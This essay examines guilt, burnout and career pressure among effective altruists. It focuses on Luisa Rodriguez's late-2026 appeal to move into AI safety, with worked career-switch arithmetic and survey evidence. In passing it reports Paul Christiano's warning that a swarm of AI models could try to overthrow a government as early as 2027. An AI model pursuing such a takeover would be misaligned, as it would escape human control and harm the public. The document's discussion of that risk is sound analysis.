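| People who fall short should feel guilty | A further claim that guilt is useful or deserved |

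Only the conclusions about spending charitable money well and comparing careers come from the movement's stated principles. The others come from a stricter reading that many members adopt, often because they found Singer's argument convincing before they read a definition of effective altruism. They may be right to accept it, but someone who rejects it can still be an effective altruist.

The conclusion about guilt is the hardest to justify, even for the strictest utilitarian. Smart discusses the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. He thinks that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong, given what it led to, but that blaming him might make him neurotic, and then he would shoe even more horses badly. A researcher could likewise believe that she ought to have worked on Sunday and still have no good reason to punish herself for not doing so.

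Williams thought this was hard to put into practice. People who see blame only as a tool for changing behaviour will struggle to blame themselves sincerely, because they know they are using it as a tool. And a researcher who sincerely believes she did wrong on Sunday probably won't stop feeling guilty just because someone shows her that guilt is useless.

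## How urgency and scarce jobs put pressure on career choices

On 30 November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked her audience to drop other work and go into AI safety. Her appeal added time pressure for listeners who already felt they owed the world a great deal. Those who answer it will compete for scarce jobs in a community where friends, employers and funders are often the same people.

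### An appeal to apply before Christmas

Rodriguez addressed *It's still up to us in 2027* to people who think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, might be only a year or two away. When such people asked her whether to move into AI safety, she used to say "Yeah, maybe", because many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. In this piece, she instead told anyone who thought they could do the work to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She found it "extremely painful" to ask this of people working on other problems, and told them they could go back to those problems if the world got through this period.

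Her reason is that AI companies may soon leave AI development to their own models, with only a handful of people involved. She thinks this could lead to a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, which would make 2027 the last year when most people could affect the outcome, though she acknowledges there may be more time.

Much of the alarm that month came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside can judge how good it is.

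Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures soon afterwards. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence that powerful within a year if nobody slows down.

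Rodriguez also said she would like to spend the next year working normal hours and thinking about a second child. She won't, she said, because "I don't think I could live with myself" if she held back in what might be the last year that mattered. Later she told listeners not to think about switching "guiltily in the back of your mind" until February.

Rodriguez never says that people who stay in their jobs ought to feel guilty. But a listener who shares her forecast and wants a baby in 2027 will easily apply the same standard to herself. Rodriguez comforts people who apply and fail by saying they will know they gave it their best shot, but even this is relief from self-reproach. It helps people who can act on that feeling, though someone who has sick parents to look after, or lacks the skills the field wants, is left with the self-reproach and no way to relieve it.

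### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez takes her arithmetic from Claire Zabel, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving that looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). Rodriguez discloses her organisation's funding from Coefficient Giving.

Suppose there is a year left, and it takes three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed. That leaves nine useful months. Waiting a month before starting leaves eight, so the delay costs a ninth of the total, or 11 per cent. With *H* months left, *s* months to switch and *d* months of delay, the general formula is:

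*share lost = d ÷ (H − s)*

| Months left | Useful months after a three-month switch | Share lost by waiting one month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 12 | 9 | 11% |
| 24 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 60 | 57 | 1.8% |
| 120 | 117 | 0.9% |

The percentages are a little misleading, because she loses one month of work in every row. If a month of AI safety work is worth the same whenever she does it, waiting until January does as much harm with five years left as with one. Delay is worse on the short horizon only if each month counts for more. That may well be true, since few people will have the chance to help in time. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives this kind of neglectedness as a reason to act on shorter timelines.

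A short horizon also makes switching less worthwhile. A three-month switch takes up a quarter of a one-year horizon but only a twentieth of a five-year one, and someone who needs nine months to switch would have three useful months left out of twelve. Three months is also optimistic for many people. The deadline for MATS's January cohort had passed nearly three months before the appeal came out. Expecting superintelligence sooner therefore gives people more reason to hurry if they can switch quickly, but less reason to switch at all if they can't.

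### The chance of failing and the job left behind

Zabel's calculation assumes that the person finds a useful job. To see what happens when that is uncertain, suppose, using invented figures, that a malaria researcher does 4 units of good a month and would do 10 in AI safety. There are 12 months left, and she needs three of them to prepare. If nobody in AI safety hires her, she spends the other nine on malaria work.

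| Expected good over the year | 30% chance of a job | 10% chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| She stays where she is | 48 | 48 |
| She resigns, then prepares for three months | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| She prepares in the evenings and keeps her job meanwhile | 64.2 | 53.4 |

Resigning first is worth it only if her chance of getting an AI job is above about 22 per cent. Preparing in the evenings is better than staying put at any chance above zero, provided she can manage both her current job and the preparation. If she prepares this way and has a 30 per cent chance of a job, waiting a month lowers the year's total by only 1.8 units, or about 3 per cent. This is much less than 11 per cent because she keeps doing malaria work during the delay and might never have got the AI job anyway.

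The example supports the most modest advice in the appeal, which Rodriguez takes from Calum Best. Best, who moved from global health to AI safety, was stuck for two years because the decision felt so big. He recommends starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading. Rodriguez doesn't tell anyone to resign before they have an offer.

The result depends heavily on the 10 and the 4. If AI safety work did a thousand times as much good as malaria work, which is roughly the gap in 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores, it would be worth resigning for a one-in-3,000 chance of a job. People who believe in such a gap will feel enormous pressure to switch, and no realistic number of rejections should put them off. Anyone who doubts those scores has much less reason to switch.

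Rodriguez's assurance that people can return to their old work is true of only some jobs. Even 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* acknowledges that people starting out in academia probably can't pivot without weakening their academic job prospects. Weaker prospects would hurt them in the futures where AI turns out to be slower or safer than Rodriguez fears, because they would still need a career.

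Exhaustion matters for the same reason. Suppose someone works longer hours than normal, gets a fifth more done for 12 months and then can't work for six. After the first 12 months, she is 2.4 months' worth of work ahead of a colleague who kept to a steady pace, which helps if there was only a year to do the work. By month 18, she is 3.6 months' worth behind. *changing the world for the worse* describes its writer leaving a job in effective altruism burned out, in the month FTX collapsed, and spending years feeling vaguely guilty about it.

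### How sure anyone can be about the date

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Rodriguez, but people in and around AI safety had spent the month arguing about the forecasts behind her appeal.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wrote that superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028 if nobody intervened, so preventing a catastrophe could require pausing or greatly slowing development within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agreed that the world could pass a point of no return in 2027, but also wrote in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating" and told readers to be ready to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal. Mother Jones found that even within the AI safety community, most people thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

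Rodriguez calls the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a recent convert because he has suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would leave several more years for work. Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from some months before METR's report, covered a wider range. He gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

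A listener could combine such views by taking Christiano's one in three as the chance that she has 12 months, and assuming she has 60 months otherwise. A month's delay would then use up about 4 per cent of her useful time on average, which is a good reason to start soon but hardly a reason to panic.

Forecasts can also change faster than people can change careers. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours pushed back its forecast for AGI, but later that year one of its hosts told people that 2027 might be their last chance. The previous year, LintzA (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, had told people in AI safety that there was a good chance they were "entering crunch time" and should rethink their plans. Anyone who gave up an 18-month course because of that post could have finished it by the summer of 2026, and it would have been useful by now. LintzA may still have been right, since the warnings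 have grown stronger.

Some effective altruists argue for planning around short timelines anyway, because work suited to longer ones can wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes this. Building an AI safety community in China, for example, would probably take many years, so people who put it off lose time if AI comes later than they feared. Delaney also thinks building career capital and growing the field suit medium to long timelines.

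Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that people still have time to position themselves under all but the most extreme short-timeline views. Rodriguez presumably holds one of those extreme views, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But a student who trusts them both would still have to choose between starting a long course of training and applying for jobs this month, based on a forecast she can't check.

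### Whether she was right to say it

The best defence of Rodriguez is that she believes what she said. If she thinks humanity may have a year left, and people ask her what to do, a soothing "maybe" would mislead them. She was also speaking to people who already shared her fears and whose plans for the next year were the same as they had been five years earlier. She was candid about the drawbacks, including the rejections, the work and the chance that it would come to nothing.

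80,000 Hours doesn't tell everyone to change jobs, either. Its advice on personal fit gives many people a good reason to stay where they are. Five days before the appeal, it published a list by Rob Wiblin of seven projects on AI risk that millions of people could help with. The list is one of seven November pieces in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), most of them about an approaching crisis.

The defence justifies Rodriguez's warning better than it justifies how she phrased it. Being candid about a one-in-three chance also means being candid about the other two-thirds, which she covers in a couple of sentences. She limits her request to people who think they could do the work, but then tells them "you're exactly the kind of person AI safety needs", which she can't know about an audience she has never met. Someone poorly suited to the field would have done better to learn that from her than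 from a dozen employers.

### More applicants than places

MATS now has an admission rate almost as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer. But Rodriguez says many AI safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people. Both can be true because employers want people who already understand the field, and even Rodriguez, who covers it full-time, says she can barely keep up.

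Rodriguez also passes on a warning from colleagues who advise people on switching careers. Reasonably often, once people see how much work it takes, "a lot of them drop out". She doesn't say how many, and both of her examples are successes. Her colleague Luca built his own platform for matching people with AI safety jobs, which led someone to recommend him to 80,000 Hours. Anca Florescu, who had run operations at an education company for about 15 years, used 80,000 Hours' AI adviser. Rodriguez tells listeners who doubt that this chatbot can help them that "it can", but one person's experience isn't enough to show that.

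People whose career switches fail seldom write about them. An exception is *an ai safety career switch postmortem*, by a former software developer with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and some coaching from 80,000 Hours. The writer treated the unsuccessful switch like a software failure, set out what went wrong, invited comments, and advised readers not to rely on a single case. A survey of people who had tried to switch would be far more useful, but the organisations that encourage switching mostly publish figures for those who succeeded.

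If an appeal like Rodriguez's works, it also makes rejection more common. Suppose 500 people apply for 50 jobs, so 450 are rejected. If the appeal brings in another 500 applicants, 950 are rejected. Employers will probably hire somewhat better people, so the field gains, but the applicants bear most of the burden.

*Uncommon career advice* recommends applying too often rather than too rarely, because applying is a skill people learn by doing. If each application had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, ten would give someone a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer. The real chance is lower because employers look for similar things and tend to turn down the same people.

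In 2018 and 2019, the movement had a similar argument about jobs at effective altruist organisations of every kind. In the 2019 EA Survey, reported by Rethink Charity, 887 respondents had applied for such a job or planned to pursue one, while 207 held one. Of those 887 people, 607 had never worked at an effective altruist organisation. If a fifth of the 207 jobs came open each year, there would be about 15 of these newcomers for every vacancy, not counting applicants who didn't take the survey. Asked what kept them from getting more involved, 23 per cent of respondents said it was too hard to get an effective altruist job, and 29 per cent said too few jobs suited them.

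Half of those who described their plans named only one career path, and Rethink Charity suggested that this might contribute to the disillusionment over rejections. The figures give this explanation only limited support, because just 21 per cent of respondents who planned to work at an effective altruist organisation had no other path in mind. Most of the people likely to face rejection therefore had an alternative. They may have been disappointed because they wanted the job and had come to see it as the best thing they could do with their lives. Rodriguez says that some of her lowest points in her twenties came when she was applying for effective altruism jobs.

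### Friends, employers and funders in one circle

Rejection hurts more when it comes from people the applicant knows. Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area will have close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and socialise online only with others in those circles. Academics often marry each other too, but a historian rejected by a university doesn't usually live with members of the hiring committee.

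Having contacts in the field helps people find work. Alex Altair, who was hiring for Dovetail, a small research team, told Transformer that vetting a stranger from the internet takes effort, and "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". In the 2019 survey, among people who had applied to effective altruist organisations, those who had organised an event or belonged to the movement's forum were more likely to have worked at one, while a PhD made no detectable difference. The survey can't show which came first, since people with such jobs may later organise events. But newcomers clearly think contacts matter, and in October 2026 80,000 Hours published tips on meeting AI safety people in the Bay Area without moving there.

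The same closeness can make it hard to leave. A researcher who decides she would rather teach may have to explain this to her housemates, her partner and the friend who recommended her for a grant. If her salary also depends on Coefficient Giving, directly or through her employer, she has few other funders to turn to within the field.

It can also make a forecast seem better supported than it is. Mother Jones quotes three prominent warnings from November, and two came from Christiano and his wife, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Each may have good reasons, but someone who hears the same date from her boss, her flatmate and a podcast may count three independent opinions when all three trace back to the same few people.

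### Being asked to switch again

Ideas about the best career have changed several times in the movement's short history. In the 2019 survey, which let people choose several paths, 38 per cent planned to earn to give, although effective altruists had already debated for some years whether only a few people should do that in the long run. About as many wanted to work for an effective altruist organisation, while others were urging the movement to pay more attention to careers elsewhere.

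By 2026, anyone working on something other than AI was under pressure. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, a forum thread from August 2026, a commenter called Dicentra found it "very weird and confusing" that people could come to expect advanced AI soon without reconsidering jobs in other fields. The remark was polite and the question was fair, but someone who gives grants to malaria charities learns from it that her peers find her choice hard to understand.

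People already working in AI safety face pressure too. In October Wiblin told staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current project was their best opportunity and, if it wasn't, to "move immediately". Jurkovic wrote in November that most nontechnical people in AI safety weren't doing anything likely to produce results within a year. He thought they should probably lobby the AI companies or the state of California instead, or the federal government if there was an incident much worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

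Advisers ought to change their advice when the evidence changes. But if each switch takes three months and the advice changes every year, a person who always follows it spends a quarter of her time switching. She may still do more good than someone who never moves, though a mid-career specialist has much more to lose from each switch than a student who hasn't chosen a career yet.

### Criticism of people who join AI companies

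People who take jobs at AI companies can face criticism from the same community that recommended those jobs. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) described overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for "selling out" to a large AI lab. Eevee asked effective altruists not to judge other people's career choices unless invited to, at least when those people worked on safety, because outsiders rarely know someone's reasons for taking a job, unsolicited advice is annoying, and nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work.

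The post ended with a score of minus 4, while the top reply, by Habryka, scored plus 60. He argued that most of a person's impact probably comes from their career, so their career should affect their standing in the community. He said he would respect people less for working on the most advanced AI, and that without a very good reason they shouldn't benefit from the movement's trust and institutions. He also said critics shouldn't be unpleasant about it or press people with "some kind of implied social consensus". That kind of pressure is hard to avoid when the penalty he proposes is a loss of standing. One reader wrote that he had never seriously thought of effective altruism as a sect until he read the discussion.

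Eevee later clarified that the post was about safety staff, not people who make AI more powerful. Habryka replied that companies can call a job "safety" even if its main result is more revenue. Another commenter, levin, made the strongest case for speaking up, arguing that a rule against criticism would keep people from learning that others think their work is harmful, and that more confrontation might have been valuable at FTX. This is a good argument for a frank conversation between two people who know each other, but a much weaker one for jokes at parties. Eevee recalled being "lambasted" at another party for saying "I work on AI", and having to explain that the work was nothing cutting-edge.

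By November 2026 some people said that employees who take the danger seriously should resign, whatever their role. Alexander called this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises him as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the world will need companies whose staff care about safety. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works.

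Safety researchers at AI companies face conflicting advice. Zabel's list of the most useful work, which Rodriguez repeats, includes influencing AI companies from inside as an employee. Supporters of SURA would tell them to leave. Zabel thinks that how these employees use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there, but speaking up is risky. In October, 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI had just fired three people who were working to keep its models monitorable, and a month later 80,000 Hours described new clauses in the industry that gag staff.

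## What is known about guilt and burnout in the movement

Many effective altruists feel guilty about not doing more. It is much less clear whether the movement causes this guilt or mostly attracts people who already felt it, and nobody appears to have tested whether guilt changes the careers they choose.

Evidence that AI safety researchers feel guilty does not show that the movement caused the guilt or influenced their choice of job, though people often treat it as if it did. A researcher who feels guilty every evening may have felt the same way as a student, before she had heard of the movement, and she may have chosen the same job anyway.

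### Three people's accounts

The most detailed account comes from a man who helped build EA Global and became director of growth at CEA's American branch. He got involved in 2013 after reading an article that used dead children as a unit of currency, on the assumption that charity could save a life for about $800. He worked out that he could raise that much in about the time it takes to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer.

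One effective altruist started working 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included. He gave up his art, his old friends, phoning his mother and the hope of becoming a father, and he looked down on effective altruists who still cooked elaborate dinners. After a couple of years he was worn out. He let himself have hobbies again, but only to recover for work, and he ended up feeling worse. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying in bed, and for part of that time he wanted to die.

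He tried therapy, medication, exercise and much else, but was afraid they might work, because then he would have to go back to treating himself as a machine. He began to recover after asking himself where his obligation came from. He could find nobody who would punish him for dropping it, and decided he had been using it to force himself to do something he already wanted to do. He still wants to help people, but he no longer thinks love and dancing are worthwhile only if they make him more useful.

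One member clearly felt terrible guilt, by his own account. The movement's ideas seem to have contributed, since he says he had previously been the happiest person he knew. But the article's writer gave him advice that might have spared him some of the guilt. When he asked the writer to apply the same reasoning to time, the writer refused and told him that nobody could do only effective things all the time "without going crazy".

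He believes his experience is common among the movement's most devoted members. He knew many of them, so his opinion is some evidence. But he offers no figures, and people who had been through something similar were probably more likely to discuss their experiences with him than people who were fine.

The second account is by an animal rights activist who helped found a legal non-profit and first came across Singer's drowning child thought experiment at 26. Singer visited the group in 2023, and the activist read his essay on famine that summer. The essay strengthened the activist's belief that anyone who didn't work as hard as they could for animals was "a moral failure". That winter, after a painful break-up, the activist burned out and quit.

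Eight months of travel didn't end the guilt, because travelling seemed selfish. The activist kept putting Singer's argument to other travellers, and took their failure to refute it as proof that it was right. A Dutch climate activist in a Taiwanese hostel replied that nobody can carry the weight of the whole world. Later, with a therapist's help, the activist traced much of the guilt to a lonely childhood. A brother's severe illness had taken up most of their parents' attention, and being good had meant not needing anything.

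Effective altruism is less to blame in this account. The activist had spent years in the Californian animal rights movement, which gives people its own reasons to feel guilty, and thinks the guilt began long before Singer's essay. The activist also returned to the same work and still accepts Singer's principle, but no longer relies on good deeds to feel worth something.

The third account, from the effective altruism forum, is mainly an argument by a writer with a mental health background that the movement is bad for mental health because its introductory material makes maximising look like the ideal. The writer saw students in an online reading group for newcomers who had no careers yet but were trying to justify why they weren't doing more. People who wanted to work in AI safety wondered whether they should leave a place for a hypothetical applicant who was cleverer and more committed.

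The writer also criticises the habit of ranking careers in a spreadsheet. Someone who does this can easily underestimate how much she needs sleep, company or work she enjoys, and then pick a job that makes her miserable without achieving much. The problem may be worse for people with autism or ADHD if the advice assumes they can work in ways they can't.

The examples are believable and suggest ways the movement could cause guilt, but the writer admits to having no numbers. One person who replied had found the movement "pretty emotionally difficult" at times, but pointed out that most people in the EA Survey reported neutral or good effects on their mental health. They also said that special support for effective altruists doesn't prove they have unusual problems, because some therapists also specialise in treating doctors or the clergy.

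### How common guilt and burnout are

The most recent figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, ran in 2026. He and Luisa Rodriguez discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode recorded in June. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risks such as AI, on animal welfare or on building the movement. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in the field for less than ten years.

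Given a list of difficulties, 56 per cent of respondents said they had experienced guilt and 59 per cent burnout. The typical respondent ticked six items. Just over half said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Very few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

With about 80 respondents, the sampling error on the figure for guilt is around 11 percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger problem, since people who have struggled may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling. A list also reminds people of feelings they might not have mentioned unprompted, and a person who feels bad about one missed deadline counts the same as someone who can't enjoy a weekend. The survey therefore shows that guilt is common among people who do this work, but not how common severe guilt is. Greenberg and Rodriguez also didn't give separate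 results for AI safety.

A forum writer who works in AI safety asked an AI model how much the problems described in these results reduce the field's total output. The model estimated a loss of 6 to 7 per cent. The writer admitted to having only skimmed its reasoning, so the figure is little better than a guess.

Reports from inside the field fit the survey. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a 2026 summer at Constellation, the shared workspace, where the writer saw "a fair amount of burnout" and heard similar worries from others. Rodriguez (2026) told Greenberg it seemed simply true to her that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty, and that it felt "kind of crazy" to think she could change this.

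Earlier surveys of the movement are larger but no better at showing how common the problem is. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* covers 303 people who responded in 2018 and warns readers not to take its estimates at face value. So many respondents reported mental disorders that the analysis attributes part of the result to selection. Either the movement or the survey attracted people with such disorders, and the data can't show which.

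*2021 EA mental health survey results* reports 352 responses, with depression and anxiety the most common problems. The organisers designed the survey to learn more about members who were already struggling, so its results don't show how common these problems are across the whole movement. A 2023 survey was open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity, so it is hard to know whom it represents.

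### Compared with whom

Burnout is common in many jobs, so these figures mean little without a comparison. A commenter on the forum used an AI model to find studies of early-career academics, who are also young, ambitious and unsure of their next job.

| | Greenberg's survey | Nearest figure for academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns (6,320 PhD students) |
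| Imposter syndrome, or fear of not being good enough | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts (302 PhD students in Australia) |
| Guilt | 56% | none |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (PhD students, several studies) |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health (7,600 postdocs) |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely (222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, during the pandemic) |
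| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms (PhD students, several studies) |

The questions differ too much for a close comparison of the rows. Many more people will tick "anxiety or worry" than would meet a clinical threshold for anxiety. If Greenberg is right that very few of his respondents had a clinical disorder, they may even be healthier than PhD students in this respect. However, people too ill to work were unlikely to answer his survey.

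PhD students are also a low standard for comparison. *Behind the graduate mental health crisis in science* notes that researchers declared a crisis in 2018, after finding that graduate students were significantly more likely than their peers in the general population to report anxiety and depression. The mental health of people in AI safety could therefore be no worse than that of academics and still be worse than that of most people their age.

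Another commenter drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is stressful because it pays badly and has too few secure jobs for its PhDs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as anxious, the commenter argued, the work itself must be stressful.

One commenter said that many jobs in AI safety are insecure. Fellowships often last only about three months, while a postdoc usually lasts at least a year. Of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done another as well. In one group of 18 MATS fellows, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed five months after their extensions ended.

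The reply seems right about people starting out, whose anxiety could come largely from the difficulty of finding a secure job, as it does in academia. Job insecurity is a less convincing explanation of guilt, which can easily persist in someone with a permanent job and a good salary. Guilt is also the one difficulty for which the commenter found no academic figure, although many PhD students must feel guilty about taking a day off.

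### Whether the movement is the cause

The EA Survey includes a question about whether the movement's ideas and community have improved or worsened respondents' mental health. It has no question about guilt, but it has the largest samples. According to *EA Survey 2022*, 3,567 people took part that year, and 2,078 took part in 2024, though not everyone answered every question.

| Effect on mental health | 2022 | 2024 |
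|---|---|---|
| Improved | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| About the same | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| Worsened | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Don't know | about 11% | 9.4% |

More than twice as many respondents reported an improvement as reported harm, which suggests that the movement is not making most of its members miserable. But one respondent in seven (14.3 per cent) did report harm. At the same rate, over 1,400 people in a movement of 10,000 active members would report it.

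Highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to report either harm or benefit to their mental health. In 2024, 18.3 per cent of them said it had got worse, compared with 8.9 per cent of less engaged respondents, and 39.9 per cent said it had improved, compared with 32.9 per cent. The two groups' average scores were almost identical. The higher rate of harm gives some support to the former CEA employee's view that the most devoted members are at greater risk, but even among the highly engaged, improvement was about twice as common as harm.

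People harmed badly enough to leave the movement are unlikely to have answered. For every 100 respondents in 2024, about 37 reported an improvement and 14 reported harm, a difference of 23. If every non-respondent had been harmed, 23 of them per 100 respondents would be enough to cancel that difference. If 60 per cent had been harmed and 10 per cent had benefited, it would take 46. Either number could be real, because many people try the movement and then leave.

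The 2022 survey results are weak evidence that harm isn't driving large numbers of people out of the movement. If it were, the long-standing members still taking the survey would mostly be those who had thrived, and they should report bigger improvements than newcomers. They reported slightly smaller ones, though this may be because newcomers are still enthusiastic.

People can also be wrong about what affects their mood. One commenter observed that most smokers probably think smoking is neutral or good for their mental health. Someone who has built her friendships and career around effective altruism may find it particularly hard to conclude that it makes her unhappy. But a person who is depressed for other reasons may wrongly blame the community.

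CEA's community health team reviewed this evidence in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* and found that it "lightly points" towards the movement being neutral or good for most people. The team has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also lists ways the movement can do harm. Its members know people who have had a really hard time in the community, and have sometimes had one themselves. They know of no study that compares effective altruists with people of the same age, sex, country and education, so it is unclear how effective altruists would have felt without the movement. A conscientious person who worries about AI might otherwise have worried about climate change or refugees.

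### Purpose and relief

Most of the people whose mental health improved presumably got something from the movement that they had lacked. CEA's team suggests this might include friends who share their values and colleagues who want them to succeed. In interviews with about 20 group organisers in 2021, the main reasons for staying included friendship, community, career benefits and the wish to have an impact.

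Choosing between problems can also be a relief. A person who feels responsible for every disaster in the news may stop feeling that way once she chooses one to work on. The team gives the example of someone who worries less about her own carbon emissions after discovering effective altruism. This is almost the opposite of the activist's experience, though both involve asking where one person can do the most good.

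Rodriguez remembers a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she felt she had learned something important and could do something about it. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this was common and that a constant low-level sense of emergency sometimes followed. She also reports that some of the people Greenberg surveyed felt less anxious once they had started doing concrete work.

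A study of zookeepers helps explain how the same job can both give people purpose and wear them out. In *The Call of the Wild* (2009), the management researchers Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at many zoos. Those who felt called to the work found it more meaningful and important. They also felt a stronger moral duty to do it and were more willing to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it.

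A zookeeper who feels a duty to the animals may feel that refusing an unpaid weekend shift means abandoning them. Her manager doesn't need to threaten her, and may not notice how much she gives up. An AI safety organisation can easily benefit from its staff's sacrifices in the same way, since they may believe that human lives depend on their work.

The study can't show that effective altruism causes burnout, because it measured attitudes at a single point in time and didn't ask about the movement. If anything, it is slight evidence against blaming the movement's philosophy, since zookeepers reached a similar combination of meaning and sacrifice without any argument about maximising. Effective altruism may add to the pressure by putting a number on the good that extra work does. Someone who believes that two hours of her time can save a child always has a reason to keep working, while a zookeeper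 can go home once she has fed the animals.

The community can also reward people for overworking. Greenberg worries about members competing to see who can "grind themselves the hardest", though he doubts that anyone wants the community to be like that. Rodriguez had always explained her long hours by their impact, but she came to realise that she also wanted people to admire her. Her account is better evidence that the movement contributes to overwork than its members' tiredness alone, but it is only one person's description of her own motives.

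### What people have tried

The best-documented attempt to help is the CBT Lab, run by Rethink Wellbeing, an organisation that provides mental health programmes for effective altruists. Members practise cognitive behavioural therapy in peer-guided groups, learning to notice upsetting thoughts, check whether they are accurate and change what they do in response. According to Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, more than 150 people had taken part in three 12-week rounds by early 2026.

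Rethink Wellbeing says that participants' overall wellbeing rose by 16 per cent and that their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Participants also reported productivity gains worth about eight extra working hours a week, though a Rethink Wellbeing staff member later gave a more cautious range of four to eight hours.

None of these figures comes with a control group, so part of the improvement may have happened anyway. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better 12 weeks later without it. If participants' average symptom score fell from 12 to 9 while that of similar people on a waiting list fell from 12 to 10.5, the programme would account for only half of the drop. The figures may also overstate the improvement if participants wanted to please the people who helped them, or if those who gave up halfway did not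 fill in the final questionnaire.

Cognitive behavioral therapy has worked well in many trials with other groups, so it probably helps effective altruists at least somewhat. But its usual exercise of weighing the evidence for a worrying thought can backfire with them. As Greenberg points out, people who fear an AI catastrophe have probably weighed the evidence already and concluded that the fear is reasonable. He suggests that they imagine a dial for fear and ask themselves where they would set it. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero.

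Greenberg also distinguishes between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel", terms he takes from Stephen Zerfas. Dirty fuel means motivating oneself through harsh self-criticism, which often works but does serious psychological harm. Clean fuel could be a reward, a colleague to work with, or excitement about a project. He advises people to try clean fuel on small tasks first, because they are often afraid of giving up the method that has always got them to work.

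Rethink Wellbeing uses working hours as a measure of success, which doesn't suit someone who can't stop working. If she finished the course and started going home at six, she would have improved, even though her working hours had fallen. The choice of measure is understandable, since Rethink Wellbeing has to persuade funders and people who think looking after themselves is a waste of time.

Coaching and therapy are also available. One coach counted about 80 providers in a directory for effective altruists and 122 members in an online channel for coaches and therapists. Yet outside conferences, this coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from the movement in nearly five years, and had formally coached fewer than half of those who enquired. Rethink Wellbeing says that 74 per cent of members with poor mental health have unmet needs. People may not know about these services, may be unable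 to afford them, or may feel guilty about spending time on themselves.

The former CEA employee stopped seeing therapists because they treated his altruism as the illness. A therapist who understands the movement might have kept him in treatment. But he also tried experimental therapies at an organisation of similarly devoted people that aimed to remove the psychological obstacles to working on the world's biggest problems. He still uses some of the techniques, but says the culture behind them made him worse.

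His experience is a good reason to keep at least some support separate from employers, funders and close colleagues. Peer groups are cheap, and their members understand one another's worries. But they are less useful to a researcher who wants to say she no longer believes in her project if another member might be asked to renew her grant.

Rethink Wellbeing planned to make AI safety one of the main priorities of its next round, tentatively scheduled for November 2026. The course is free because one of the movement's own funds pays for it, so a waiting list would add little cost. Comparing people on the list with people on the course would produce much better evidence than another set of before-and-after scores.

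### Whether guilt changes careers

Guilt might push people into AI safety or keep them there when they would rather do something else, which is the effect critics of the movement usually have in mind. It might also exhaust people until they leave. The evidence for this second effect is slightly better, since 45 per cent of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological difficulties. But they had only considered it, and the figure covers every difficulty on the list, not just guilt.

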